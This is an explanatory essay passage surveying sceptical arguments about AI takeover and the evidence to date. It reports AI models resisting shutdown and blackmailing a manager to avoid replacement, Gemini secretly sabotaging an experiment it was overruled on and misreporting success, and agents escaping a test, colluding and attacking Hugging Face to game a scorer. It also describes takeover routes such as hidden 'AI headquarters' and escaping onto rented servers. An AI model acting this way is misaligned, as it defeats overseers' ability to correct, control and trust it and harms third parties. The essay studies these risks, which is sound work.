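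Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University develop this kind of objection in detail in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, developing products and adopting those products. Adoption is slow where mistakes have serious consequences, because organisations have to change how they work and regulators want evidence. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to redesign their factories around the motors.

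Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what a system can do from the power it has, much of which depends on the authority people give it. They expect people to test a system in minor jobs before trusting it with important ones, and they would rely largely on familiar precautions such as limited permissions, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. Their argument is harder to answer than Pinker's because it doesn't depend on machines' goals.

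The argument that slow adoption will keep AI in check depends on people being able to withhold authority from it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so slow adoption by customers could not have prevented the break-in. A trial period in minor jobs would also fail to expose a system like Cotra's Alex, which behaves well as long as people can correct it.

Narayanan and Kapoor later explained that "normal" did not mean minor. In late 2025, they looked for common ground in a joint essay with the "AI 2027" team, whose scenario has superintelligence arriving within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until it reached very strong general ability, but that systems with that ability would not be normal at all if they arrived and spread in the near future. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved and that AI should not control critical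 systems. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how soon AI with very strong general ability will exist and how much the rest of the world could slow it down.

Bareis and colleagues complain that almost none of the 81 papers they reviewed discuss the chips, energy, institutions and company interests on which AI depends. They name Thorstad as an exception, because he argues that growth in AI ability will run into physical limits. The complaint is fair to those papers but can't be extended to the whole debate, since they searched two databases of academic journals in September 2024 and acknowledge that most writing on the subject appears elsewhere. Kulveit and Davidson each published long discussions of institutions in 2025.

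A related argument is that people would have many chances to intervene. Blake Richards and three other AI researchers wrote in the magazine Noema in 2023 that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips, and would look after us as we look after plants that make oxygen. They argued that it could do without us only in a fully automated economy, which people would have to build first. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into networks and hide copies of itself. These replies depend on the machine succeeding at nearly everything it tries, which Pinker doubts. The chances to intervene might be enough to stop a weaker system.

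In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) focuses on the intelligence explosion. He grants that some systems already improve parts of their own machinery. AlphaEvolve, for example, proposes changes to algorithms, including some that engineers use to train its own language model. But people still set the goals and design the tests. He compares this to attempts to create life in a laboratory, where chemists have made many of a cell's components but have never made them work together as a living cell. He also asks what score a machine could maximise to get from Newton's physics to general relativity.

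Klainerman wrote soon after OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. He accepts that many of the claimed results are correct, but argues that proving a theorem is different from inventing the concepts that make it worth proving. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, expects AI to surpass people at proofs within a few years and also to propose new conjectures and definitions. Klainerman calls this prediction irresponsible. The manuscripts don't show who is right, because they mostly address questions that people had already formulated.

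His comparison with chemistry has a weakness, since much of the difficulty for chemists is in reliable copying, and software is easy to copy. A takeover might not need new concepts either. The systems in Carlsmith's argument could be dangerous even if they couldn't discover relativity.

### Claims that have aged badly

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, catalogue dozens of sceptical arguments. Their survey is useful but not neutral, because they sort the arguments by the mistake they think each one contains. One common argument is that dangerous AI is too far away to worry about. Andrew Ng, for example, compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The survey quotes a reply that companies are already spending huge sums on more capable AI, so the situation is more like planning to move everyone to Mars without considering what they will breathe.

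Several other claims described the AI of their time, and events have overtaken them to different degrees.

| Claim | What has changed | What is left of it |
|---|---|---|
| Pinker, 2018: he knows of no projects to build a general AI | DeepMind and OpenAI already had that aim, and several companies now pursue superintelligence openly | He also finds the concept barely coherent, which is a separate objection |
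| Pinker, 2018: each program is an "idiot savant" | One language model can write essays, software and proofs | LeCun says AI mostly repeats existing knowledge outside mathematics and software |
| Pinker, 2018: no program has made a move towards taking over the lab | OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company | They did not take over either company |
| LeCun, 2019: without a design for autonomous, intelligent machines, the debate is about "the sex of angels" | Companies now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks | LeCun says these agents can't foresee the results of their actions |
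| LeCun, 2023: AI is less intelligent than a cat | AI now solves problems that defeated expert mathematicians | A cat still copes better with the physical world |

LeCun's recent statements also depend partly on the limits of current AI. At an event in Seoul in October, he said today's AI is not smart enough to control humanity (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He added that AI improves gradually in many fields, so no machine with superhuman powers will suddenly appear and rule us. This second claim could remain true for much longer than the first. Gradual improvement would give people time to respond to a power-seeking machine, but it would not prevent the slow displacement that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

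### Distraction and interest

Many critics object less to the theory than to its effect on public debate. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic, said on television that humanity might not exist in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) defended Coxon against personal attacks but argued that constant attention to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made matters worse while AI is already doing harm. In *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, Spiegel (2024) similarly argues that people overestimate the danger that an armed AI will exterminate humanity and greatly underestimate the dangers of lost privacy, faked videos and systems that score citizens' behaviour.

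LeCun told Axios in *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) that a small proportion of high school students are depressed because they have read that AI will wipe out humanity. According to El Destape's *Está delirando*, he also worries that large companies will influence regulation to protect themselves from new competitors.

Swoboda and colleagues break the distraction argument into four claims: that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems instead of present ones. They find little evidence for any of these. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. In 2024 California's governor signed several laws on faked content and other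 current problems and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks, the opposite of what we would expect if politicians were neglecting the present.

Their evidence is mostly from 2023 and 2024, and some of it is out of date. They cite President Biden's executive order on AI as proof that governments still cared about bias and fraud, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Risto Uuk, a co-author, also works for the Future of Life Institute. Bareis and colleagues take the opposite view, that attention is limited and attention given to one future is lost to other problems. This is clearly true of a single parliamentary hearing but less clear for a whole society, where alarm about one danger of AI may make people curious about the rest. No one has measured what the debate would have been like without the talk of extinction.

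Arguments about motive apply to both sides. Companies may benefit from describing their products as almost unimaginably powerful. But Swoboda and colleagues note that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the harm they did, and that warning of catastrophe invites regulation. Perfil points out that LeCun competes with the companies he criticises. His company, AMI Labs, is developing systems that he expects to replace language models. These financial interests are a good reason to check what each side says, but not a reason to assume it is false.

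Even if talk of extinction distracts people, a takeover might still happen. A sceptic who concludes that researchers should stop studying it also has to show that the danger is very small or that the same effort would do more good elsewhere. Some work, such as testing whether a system stays within its permissions, helps with both present and future dangers. But removing biased text from training data may reduce discrimination now and would probably do little to prevent a takeover, so a regulator with a small staff would have to choose between that and work on takeover.

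## Do AI systems seek power? The evidence so far

Russell's coffee robot and Cotra's Alex are imaginary. Since 2025, researchers have been able to test real AI agents, and in 2026 some of those agents broke into computers they had no permission to use.

To count as seeking power, a system would need an aim its makers did not intend. It would also have to act on that aim, not just talk about power, for example by gaining access it had not been given or preventing people from stopping it. It would have to do this in many situations, because a single case might come from odd wording in one test. Suppose a museum's bird-counting system once kept running after the director tried to switch it off, because two of her instructions contradicted each other. That would probably be confusion. Confusion would be a poor explanation if the system protected its power supply all summer, whatever she wrote.

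### What was missing in 2023

Rose Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) is a useful baseline because she finished it before companies sold agents that could work alone for hours. She found strong evidence of *specification gaming*, in which a system meets its goal as written but not the purpose behind it. An OpenAI agent in a boat-racing game, for example, earned points by driving in circles and crashing instead of finishing the race. A healthcare algorithm in use in 2019 estimated how ill patients were by predicting the cost of their care. Hospitals spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm rated them as healthier than they were.

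The evidence for goal misgeneralisation was weaker. Every example Hadshar found came from a demonstration, and because researchers could see only what a system did, they could not tell whether it had learned a wrong goal or just a crude habit.

On power-seeking, Hadshar found strong arguments but "no public empirical examples". Agents had sought power in toy environments, and language models had written that they wanted more, but the models might have been imitating their training text. One possible reason for the lack of examples was that the systems of the time did not pursue goals consistently enough. Hadshar concluded that nobody could be very confident that power-seeking posed a large existential risk, or that it posed none. The six researchers she interviewed all worked on existential risk, so the review included little input from sceptics.

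### The shutdown experiments

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave AI models easy maths problems. After the third problem, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next one. Palisade had instructed the model to allow the shutdown. According to TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts*, OpenAI's codex-mini sabotaged the shutdown in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1. Models from Anthropic, Google and xAI complied in every run that included the instruction.

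Palisade later extended the experiment to thirteen models. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs when they weren't told to accept shutdown. He doesn't find this surprising, since the models had a task to finish and no reason to see the shutdown as more than an interruption. An instruction to comply reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was 67% when it was told to shut down even if the task was unfinished, and 2% when it was told that shutdown outranked every other instruction.

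Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* gives quite different figures for Grok 4, reporting that its resistance to shutdown rose from 93% to 97% under stricter instructions. Thorstad's figures are for instructions in the user's message, so the two accounts may describe different versions of the test. Either way, small changes in the wording or placement of the instructions seem to have had large effects.

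That sensitivity is the main reason to doubt that the models wanted to survive. A Google DeepMind team read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote during the same test and concluded, in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, that the model was making a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main job. Resistance vanished when the prompt stated clearly that shutdown came first. Thorstad reports that it also vanished when the team told three leading models that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted harder when told this.

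Palisade accepts that unclear instructions may have contributed but says they "can't be the whole explanation". In the online discussion of *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, one participant argued that the models recognise that avoiding shutdown would help them, but don't find this reason strong enough to override an explicit order. Another distinguished models that avoid shutdown because it would interrupt their current task from models that protect themselves whatever they are doing. The experiments are good evidence only for the first tendency.

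Thorstad adds that nothing harmful would have happened if the models had kept running, that Palisade studied only one kind of task, and that most of the stubborn resistance came from one model. These points fairly limit what the experiments show about catastrophe. But Russell's coffee robot doesn't value its own survival either, and some of Palisade's models seem to have behaved similarly. A clear order usually fixed the problem in these experiments, where the researchers knew which conflict to expect, but that is less reassuring for long tasks, where nobody can list every conflict in advance.

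### Models that faced replacement

In a 2025 test, Anthropic gave AI models control of email at an invented company. A model could work out from the messages that a manager planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 threatened in 96% of runs to reveal the affair unless the manager cancelled the shutdown.

The researchers found that, of the sixteen models they tested, those from every major developer did some harm in at least some cases. The harm included blackmail, leaking company secrets and, in an extreme scenario, actions that could have killed someone. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces part of the researchers' account for a survey, including the finding about every major developer.

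Critics object that the scenario was contrived. Emails about the affair and the shutdown arrive in the same inbox on the same day, and the model has few other ways to avoid being shut down. The scenario was also partly meant to persuade. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said that the point of the exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers". A scenario chosen to shock people can show that a behaviour is possible, but it is a bad guide to how often the behaviour will occur.

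Models in the study often disobeyed explicit instructions not to cause harm, and they behaved worse when they wrote that the situation was real, according to The Jerusalem Post. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the manager in about 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, compared with about 7% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. These findings make the study harder to dismiss, but what a model writes about its situation may not reflect what drives its behaviour, so the comparison is suggestive but not conclusive.

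Anthropic researchers later looked for the cause in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). They considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but they now mostly blame a gap in the safety training. That training was nearly all chats, while in the test the model was using tools and acting on its own. They think it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

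To fix the behaviour, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained why the good choice was right, it fell to about 3%. They got the same improvement with far less text by training on conversations in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice.

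They also warn that training on situations similar to the test can hide a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in very different situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. This is a practical version of the worry about Alex. A model can improve on a test without improving in general, even if it is not plotting.

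### A year later

Some of the same researchers looked for new failures in more recent models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated research project whose staff planned to remove part of an AI model's ability to report on itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as the project's research agent, had objected, and the manager had overruled it. In one run, Gemini secretly changed the experiment so that it would have no effect, reported success, and admitted what it had done only when the manager asked direct questions.

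Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs, secretly in 11 of them. The other eleven models interfered secretly in only 1 of their 220 runs. Open interference was more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or altered the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs but told the team about it.

In this simulation, Gemini put its own moral judgement above its instructions and was not protecting itself from shutdown. Some readers may sympathise, but a system that secretly overrides people for a good reason has still taken a decision away from them, and they can't check the reason if they don't know about the decision.

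Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the scenario while testing it on Gemini and one other model, so they caution against ranking models by these figures. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. In another simulation, GPT-5.5 was too obedient. It helped a company founder mislead his investors and altered a record of a suspicious payment when he asked it to.

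### Do models act out takeover stories?

If a model blackmails someone because it is continuing a story, the stories in its training data matter. Kutasov and colleagues say the model most likely learned from science fiction what to expect of AIs. Anthropic was less cautious in public. The Next Web (2026) quotes the company as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", and connects this with stories about Skynet and HAL.

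To test the idea, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on invented stories about AIs that behave well. Misbehaviour fell, even though the stories did not mention blackmail. A larger collection, which combined stories with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These results show that good examples help, but not that bad ones caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work without removing the original cause.

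In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the cause more directly. They trained four fairly small language models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed, including mentions of hostile machines such as HAL. For the other two, they added millions of artificial documents to the ordinary text, about 1% of the total, describing AIs that behaved badly in one case and well in the other. They then tested each model on thousands of questions that offered a choice between an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. Only some of the questions had matching artificial documents.

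| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary writing about AI seems to make models somewhat worse, since the model trained on little of it chose the misaligned action less often. Adding more bad examples had a small effect that did not carry over to the other questions. A model that answered at random would score 50%, so the difference between 45% and 51% is not very impressive. The good examples had by far the largest effect.

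Companies train their models further before releasing them, and Tice and colleagues imitated this stage too. Afterwards, the model whose early training included text about badly behaved AI did better than the one trained only on ordinary text. The researchers suspect that early exposure to bad behaviour can make it easier to train away, though they found that some other ways of adding such documents did lasting harm. The benefit of the good examples also lasted. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose early training included them chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained only on ordinary text.

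These small models chose between written options, and a large agent with real tools might behave differently. So far, the research gives little reason to stop writing about AI takeover, and a better reason for developers to add examples of well-behaved AIs to training data. It also means that a model that threatens someone in a test may partly be imitating fiction, though that would not make the threat any less harmful.

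### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through a test of hacking skill. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate through an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most were copies of an unreleased research model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

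OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. One of the three, Ajeya Cotra, had invented Alex four years earlier. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces the attack to an ordinary flaw in the test. The test's designers estimate 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to break into by the required method. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They believed an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer reached in the wrong way, so they wanted to find out how to fool it.

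The investigators judge that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer. Sixty-six also sought shared computers or login details more generally, and 21 sought to help other agents. These figures are approximate because an AI system sorted the motives and the investigators did not check its work closely. The scorer the agents feared did not exist. OpenAI was not checking their methods in this way, and they could have scored full marks without attacking anyone.

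The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the activity malicious and stayed out of it, and a third vetoed a proposal to email a researcher under false pretences. But more than 90% of the agents active on the board at the height of the attack took part. In about 1,300 records of agents' work, the investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which it did.

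The investigators had six days on site and far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators say they can't rule out that it misled them. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report, but the investigators say nothing it removed was important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

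The attack was part of a longer pattern. OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. In late June, agents gained administrator access to one of its internal systems, and OpenAI paused some tests while it dealt with the problem. On 9 July, before they reached Hugging Face, agents ran their own programs on a system set up by a customer of the cloud company Modal. The intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, the end of the period the investigators examined.

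Lynch and colleagues describe a smaller incident in which a different agent offered code to matplotlib, a free software project. When a volunteer rejected the code, the agent published an attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

### Cheating and ruling

The Hugging Face agents were misaligned, because they knowingly did things OpenAI did not want. Whether they were seeking power depends on what one thinks they would have done next.

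There are good reasons to doubt that the agents cheated in order to gain power. They were trying to pass a test, and a passing score would have been enough. The agent that had coordinated much of the earlier cheating appears to have stopped pursuing Hugging Face once the attack seemed unlikely to help. The investigators found only rare, weak signs that agents were trying to hide from people, although the agents often tried to get past automatic security checks. Some agents risked ending their own runs so that others could learn about the scorer, which is evidence against a strong drive to survive. The simplest explanation comes from a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, which republished a post about the attack from the blog Planned Obsolescence. The commenter suggests that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that communication and concealment were useful for this.

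But Omohundro and Bostrom predicted almost exactly this, since access, allies and secrecy help with nearly any task. The task limited these agents' ambition, and someone could give similar agents a task without a natural end, such as making as much money as possible. A group of agents can also keep a project going even if none of them wants to survive. The agent that started the message board passed its research to another with the same task and a larger budget, so the project could continue without it. One of the investigators, writing personally on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and said it might be the last.

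Agents that stop once they have a good score are much less dangerous than agents that keep gathering resources, and calling both "power-seeking" hides this difference. The difference matters a great deal for judging how close a takeover is. It matters less for deciding whether to worry about how companies train agents, because the agents in July already treated other people's property and their makers' wishes as obstacles.

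Hadshar followed Carlsmith in defining power-seeking as an AI system's active efforts to gain and keep power in ways its designers did not intend, caused by a problem with its objectives. The July attack arguably fits this definition, so her statement that there were no public examples is probably out of date. Researchers still have no example of an AI system that pursued power consistently across tasks or tried to gain lasting control over people.

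The investigation of the July attack could not settle whether the agents would have gone further, because OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to leave that question out. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future inquiries to include it and to find out whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour. METR acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. Investigators would also need access to the model. The three investigators who worked at OpenAI could not question the research model that had carried out most of the attack.

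## Could machines defeat humanity?

To gain lasting control over people, an AI system would still have to take it from them, and people own the power stations, the armies and the off switches. Sceptics often ask how a machine could do this. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe several ways nearly everyone could die, mainly because people so often ask "But how?" in debates about AI policy. They sort the possibilities by who, if anyone, intends to kill: a state, another institution, an individual, an AI system or nobody. The best-known takeover scenarios mostly involve AI systems with aims of their own, but they differ a lot in how much help those systems need from people.

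### From a secret weapon to a robot economy

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes a single system that becomes better than its makers at designing AI. It improves itself until it far surpasses people at strategy, persuasion, hacking and invention, and then prepares its treacherous turn in secret, hiding how capable it is. If its makers have cut it off from the internet, it persuades one of them to give it access. It acts openly only when it no longer needs to hide, perhaps with a sudden strike using a weapon it has invented. If it were sure nobody could interfere, it might not attack, but people would still die as its building projects destroyed the places where they live.

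Bostrom offers these details only as illustrations, and says a superintelligence would probably think of a better plan than any person could. Objections to a particular weapon therefore don't refute his argument. It also means that his scenario depends almost entirely on how superior the machine is, which nobody can test yet.

In the second part of "What Failure Looks Like" (2019), Christiano describes a takeover that would not require such genius. The world runs on many automated systems with ordinary jobs, and some of them perform well only because good performance brings them influence. People catch the clumsy ones, so the ones that remain are harder to detect. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack puts some systems in conditions that their training did not cover. They fail, other systems that rely on them fail too, and frightened people make things worse. Until then, the systems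 that seek influence have cooperated because people would have replaced them if they misbehaved. Once people can't restore order, they can no longer do this, and those systems stop cooperating.

No machine has to plan this collapse or give a signal. The collapse resembles the accumulative loss of control that *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts with an overt takeover. Christiano says little about how the machines would keep running afterwards. A breakdown bad enough to defeat governments might also cut off the machines' electricity.

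*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues, solves that problem by having people build what the machines need. In its "race" ending, an American company finds evidence that its best model is misaligned but keeps using it because a Chinese rival is close behind. The model designs a successor that shares its aims, and the government comes to trust it as an adviser. Each country's AI cites the threat from the other and gets permission to build robot factories and weapons. The two systems then make a deal and present it to their governments as a peace treaty. They jointly design a new AI to enforce the treaty, but it serves a compromise between their own goals. In 2030, when the robot economy no longer needs people, the new AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

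In the other ending, the company slows down and keeps its AI under control, but a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI systems could defeat humanity without being smarter than people, if there were enough of them. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, he expects companies to create huge numbers of AI copies because the copies are profitable. In his scenario, the copies mostly behave well while waiting for a chance to act together, as people in a revolution often do.

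| Account | Force used | Whose weapons | What people fail to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | A sudden strike, if any | The machine's own | How capable the system has become |
| Christiano, 2019 | No single attack; systems keep hold of what they already run | Whatever people have automated | How many systems behave well only because it pays |
| Karnofsky, 2022 | Open conflict, once AIs have enough resources | Human equipment that AIs operate or break into, and some they build | AI bases that officially belong to human allies |
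| *AI 2027*, 2025 | A biological attack, then drones | Products of factories that two governments approved | That the rival advisers have made a deal |

The machine in Bostrom's scenario has to invent its weapon, but in *AI 2027* governments pay for the robots out of fear of each other, much as Domin's customers do in *R.U.R.* That makes the *AI 2027* scenario easier to check, because people can count robots and factories.

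### Karnofsky's arithmetic

Karnofsky leaves aside why machines would want to win. He asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. He thinks we should worry about them even though they have no bodies on Earth, and that the same is true of AI systems.

To estimate the size of such a population, he uses a report by Cotra that compares AI systems with the human brain. He assumes that the first AI able to do any job a person can do remotely arrives around 2036. Training it takes far more computing than running it, so its makers can use the same amount of computing to run many copies:

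copies for a year = training compute ÷ (compute per second for one copy × seconds in a year)

He assumes 10³⁰ operations for training and 10¹⁴ per second for each copy. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so

10³⁰ ÷ (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 3.2 × 10⁸,

or about 300 million copies. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money, rent more computers and find cheaper ways to run themselves, so their numbers would soon grow.

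The largest recent training runs used perhaps 5 × 10²⁶ operations, though companies rarely publish the number and the newest models may have needed more. With that figure, the same calculation gives about 160,000 copies, roughly the workforce of a large technology company.

| Training compute | Compute per second for one copy | Copies for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 320 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁷ | 320,000 |
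| 5 × 10²⁶ | 10¹⁴ | 160,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 10¹⁷ | 160 |

The result depends on how much computing it takes to train a system compared with running it. Karnofsky gets hundreds of millions of copies because he assumes that human-level AI will take about 2,000 times as much computing to train as those recent models. Oddly, the less training human-level AI turns out to need, the fewer copies its makers can run with the computing that produced it.

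But this is limited comfort, because a large company owns more computers than it uses for one training run. Davidson and colleagues quote an estimate that the largest company could run a billion copies of this size in 2030. So Karnofsky's figure could be right within a few years even if his reasoning about training is wrong.

A population of that size would also be hard to hide. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second and draws about 700 watts. Running 320 million copies would take about 32 million of these chips and 22 gigawatts of electricity, about the output of twenty large nuclear reactors. Newer chips need less power, but most of the copies would still be running in buildings that people own and can find and disconnect.

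Karnofsky argues that the AIs would need "AI headquarters", places where people could not switch them off. The AIs might persuade, bribe or blackmail people into renting servers for them, or make a company's own servers look busy with ordinary work. A headquarters could then earn money and build weapons until governments hesitated to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. Even a few AIs might start this process by escaping onto rented computers. He accepts that people would probably see warning signs, but points out that revolutions often begin suddenly once enough people think they can win.

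Some critics expect a balance of power, because many companies and governments will have their own AI systems. Karnofsky replies that this won't protect people if the AIs cooperate against them. He openly assumes that they would, but this seems to be the most doubtful part of his argument. Copies of one model might cooperate, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, but systems from rival companies might betray one another to their owners.

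### RAND's search for a route to extinction

Killing everyone is harder than defeating them. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, led a 2025 study of whether AI could do it, leaving aside whether it would try. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he explains that his team of three started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to disprove it.

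RAND researchers considered three ways AI might lead to nuclear war: a government gives it a role in launch decisions, it deceives the people who make them, or it takes control without permission. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that there was "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction". Even if an AI system fired every warhead in the world, the explosions could not reach everyone, and the fallout could not cover all usable farmland. The smoke would block less sunlight than the debris from the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.

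RAND's team could not rule out extinction by engineered diseases. Vermeer thinks such an attack might kill nearly everyone it reached, but remote communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find and kill them some other way. A disease that spared one person in ten thousand would leave hundreds of thousands alive, and the species could recover from far fewer survivors.

Deliberate damage to the climate was the clearest threat. Carbon dioxide alone would not kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. But factories can make much stronger greenhouse gases, and enough of these gases would leave nowhere on Earth for people to live. The report calls this "a true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of the team's hypothesis, but adds that it is unclear what AI would contribute. Someone would also have to hide large-scale industrial production from international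 monitors.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI system would fail unless it had all of these:

- the aim of causing extinction;
- control over key physical systems, such as chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

He considers it plausible that someone will build a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally. The report also notes that an attacker could combine methods, for example by using nuclear weapons against the survivors of a pandemic.

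These findings are reassuring about accidental extinction but much less so about takeover. A machine seeking control would not need to aim for extinction, and it could keep maintenance workers alive and force them to work, as Colossus does. One argument in the online discussion of Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* is that an AI system with permanent control could take as long as it liked to deal with the people who were left. That is true, but it applies only after the machine has won.

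### Electricity, repairs and robot hands

An AI system that killed everyone in 2026 would very probably destroy itself, because machines still depend on people. RAND's team expects that if a pandemic killed enough people, "the infrastructure that AI currently depends on for functionality would almost certainly shut down". Without staff, fuel deliveries and repairs, most power grids would probably fail within days or weeks, though some dams and solar farms would last longer. Chips also wear out, and replacing them is extremely hard. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it relies on a long chain of specialised suppliers.

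This gives a sensible machine a reason not to exterminate people yet. The machine could still threaten them, because they need the power stations too, and it could rule them harshly even while depending on them, contrary to what Butler hoped.

Robots could eventually do this work. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in factories in 2024, but most of them stay in one place and repeat a few movements. Humanoid robots, which could use tools and buildings designed for people, are much rarer. The research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 in 2025. Drones are more common, and Ukraine alone makes millions a year, but people still have to charge, load and repair nearly all of them.

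The hardest part is the software. Engineers are trying to repeat the success of language models with *robotics foundation models*, which learn from text, images and other data so that one robot can do many tasks. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) say many problems must be solved before such models are practical, though they think a generally capable robot is plausible in the near future. A robot that folds shirts in a demonstration is still far from being able to find and fix a leaking pipe in a flooded basement.

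The same paper warns that millions of robots, including self-driving cars and household machines, may be "a software update away" from serving an enemy. If they share a security flaw, an attacker could take over many at once. In a crisis in the United States, the robots would greatly outnumber the officials responsible for stopping them. Most, such as robot vacuum cleaners, could do only limited harm, but cars and large drones could do more. An attacker could also take over systems other than robots. In an exercise about AI attacks, RAND also gave the AI control over water and power supplies.

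People have other advantages in a fight. Much military equipment works without the internet, and soldiers can pass orders on paper. *Extinction of the human species* points out that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone across the wide range of environments we inhabit. But a remote village could survive a takeover without being able to reverse it. Guerrillas have often outlasted stronger armies because the invaders grew tired of the war and went home, while a machine might have no home to return to and no voters pressing it to withdraw.

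### Why the obstacles might not last

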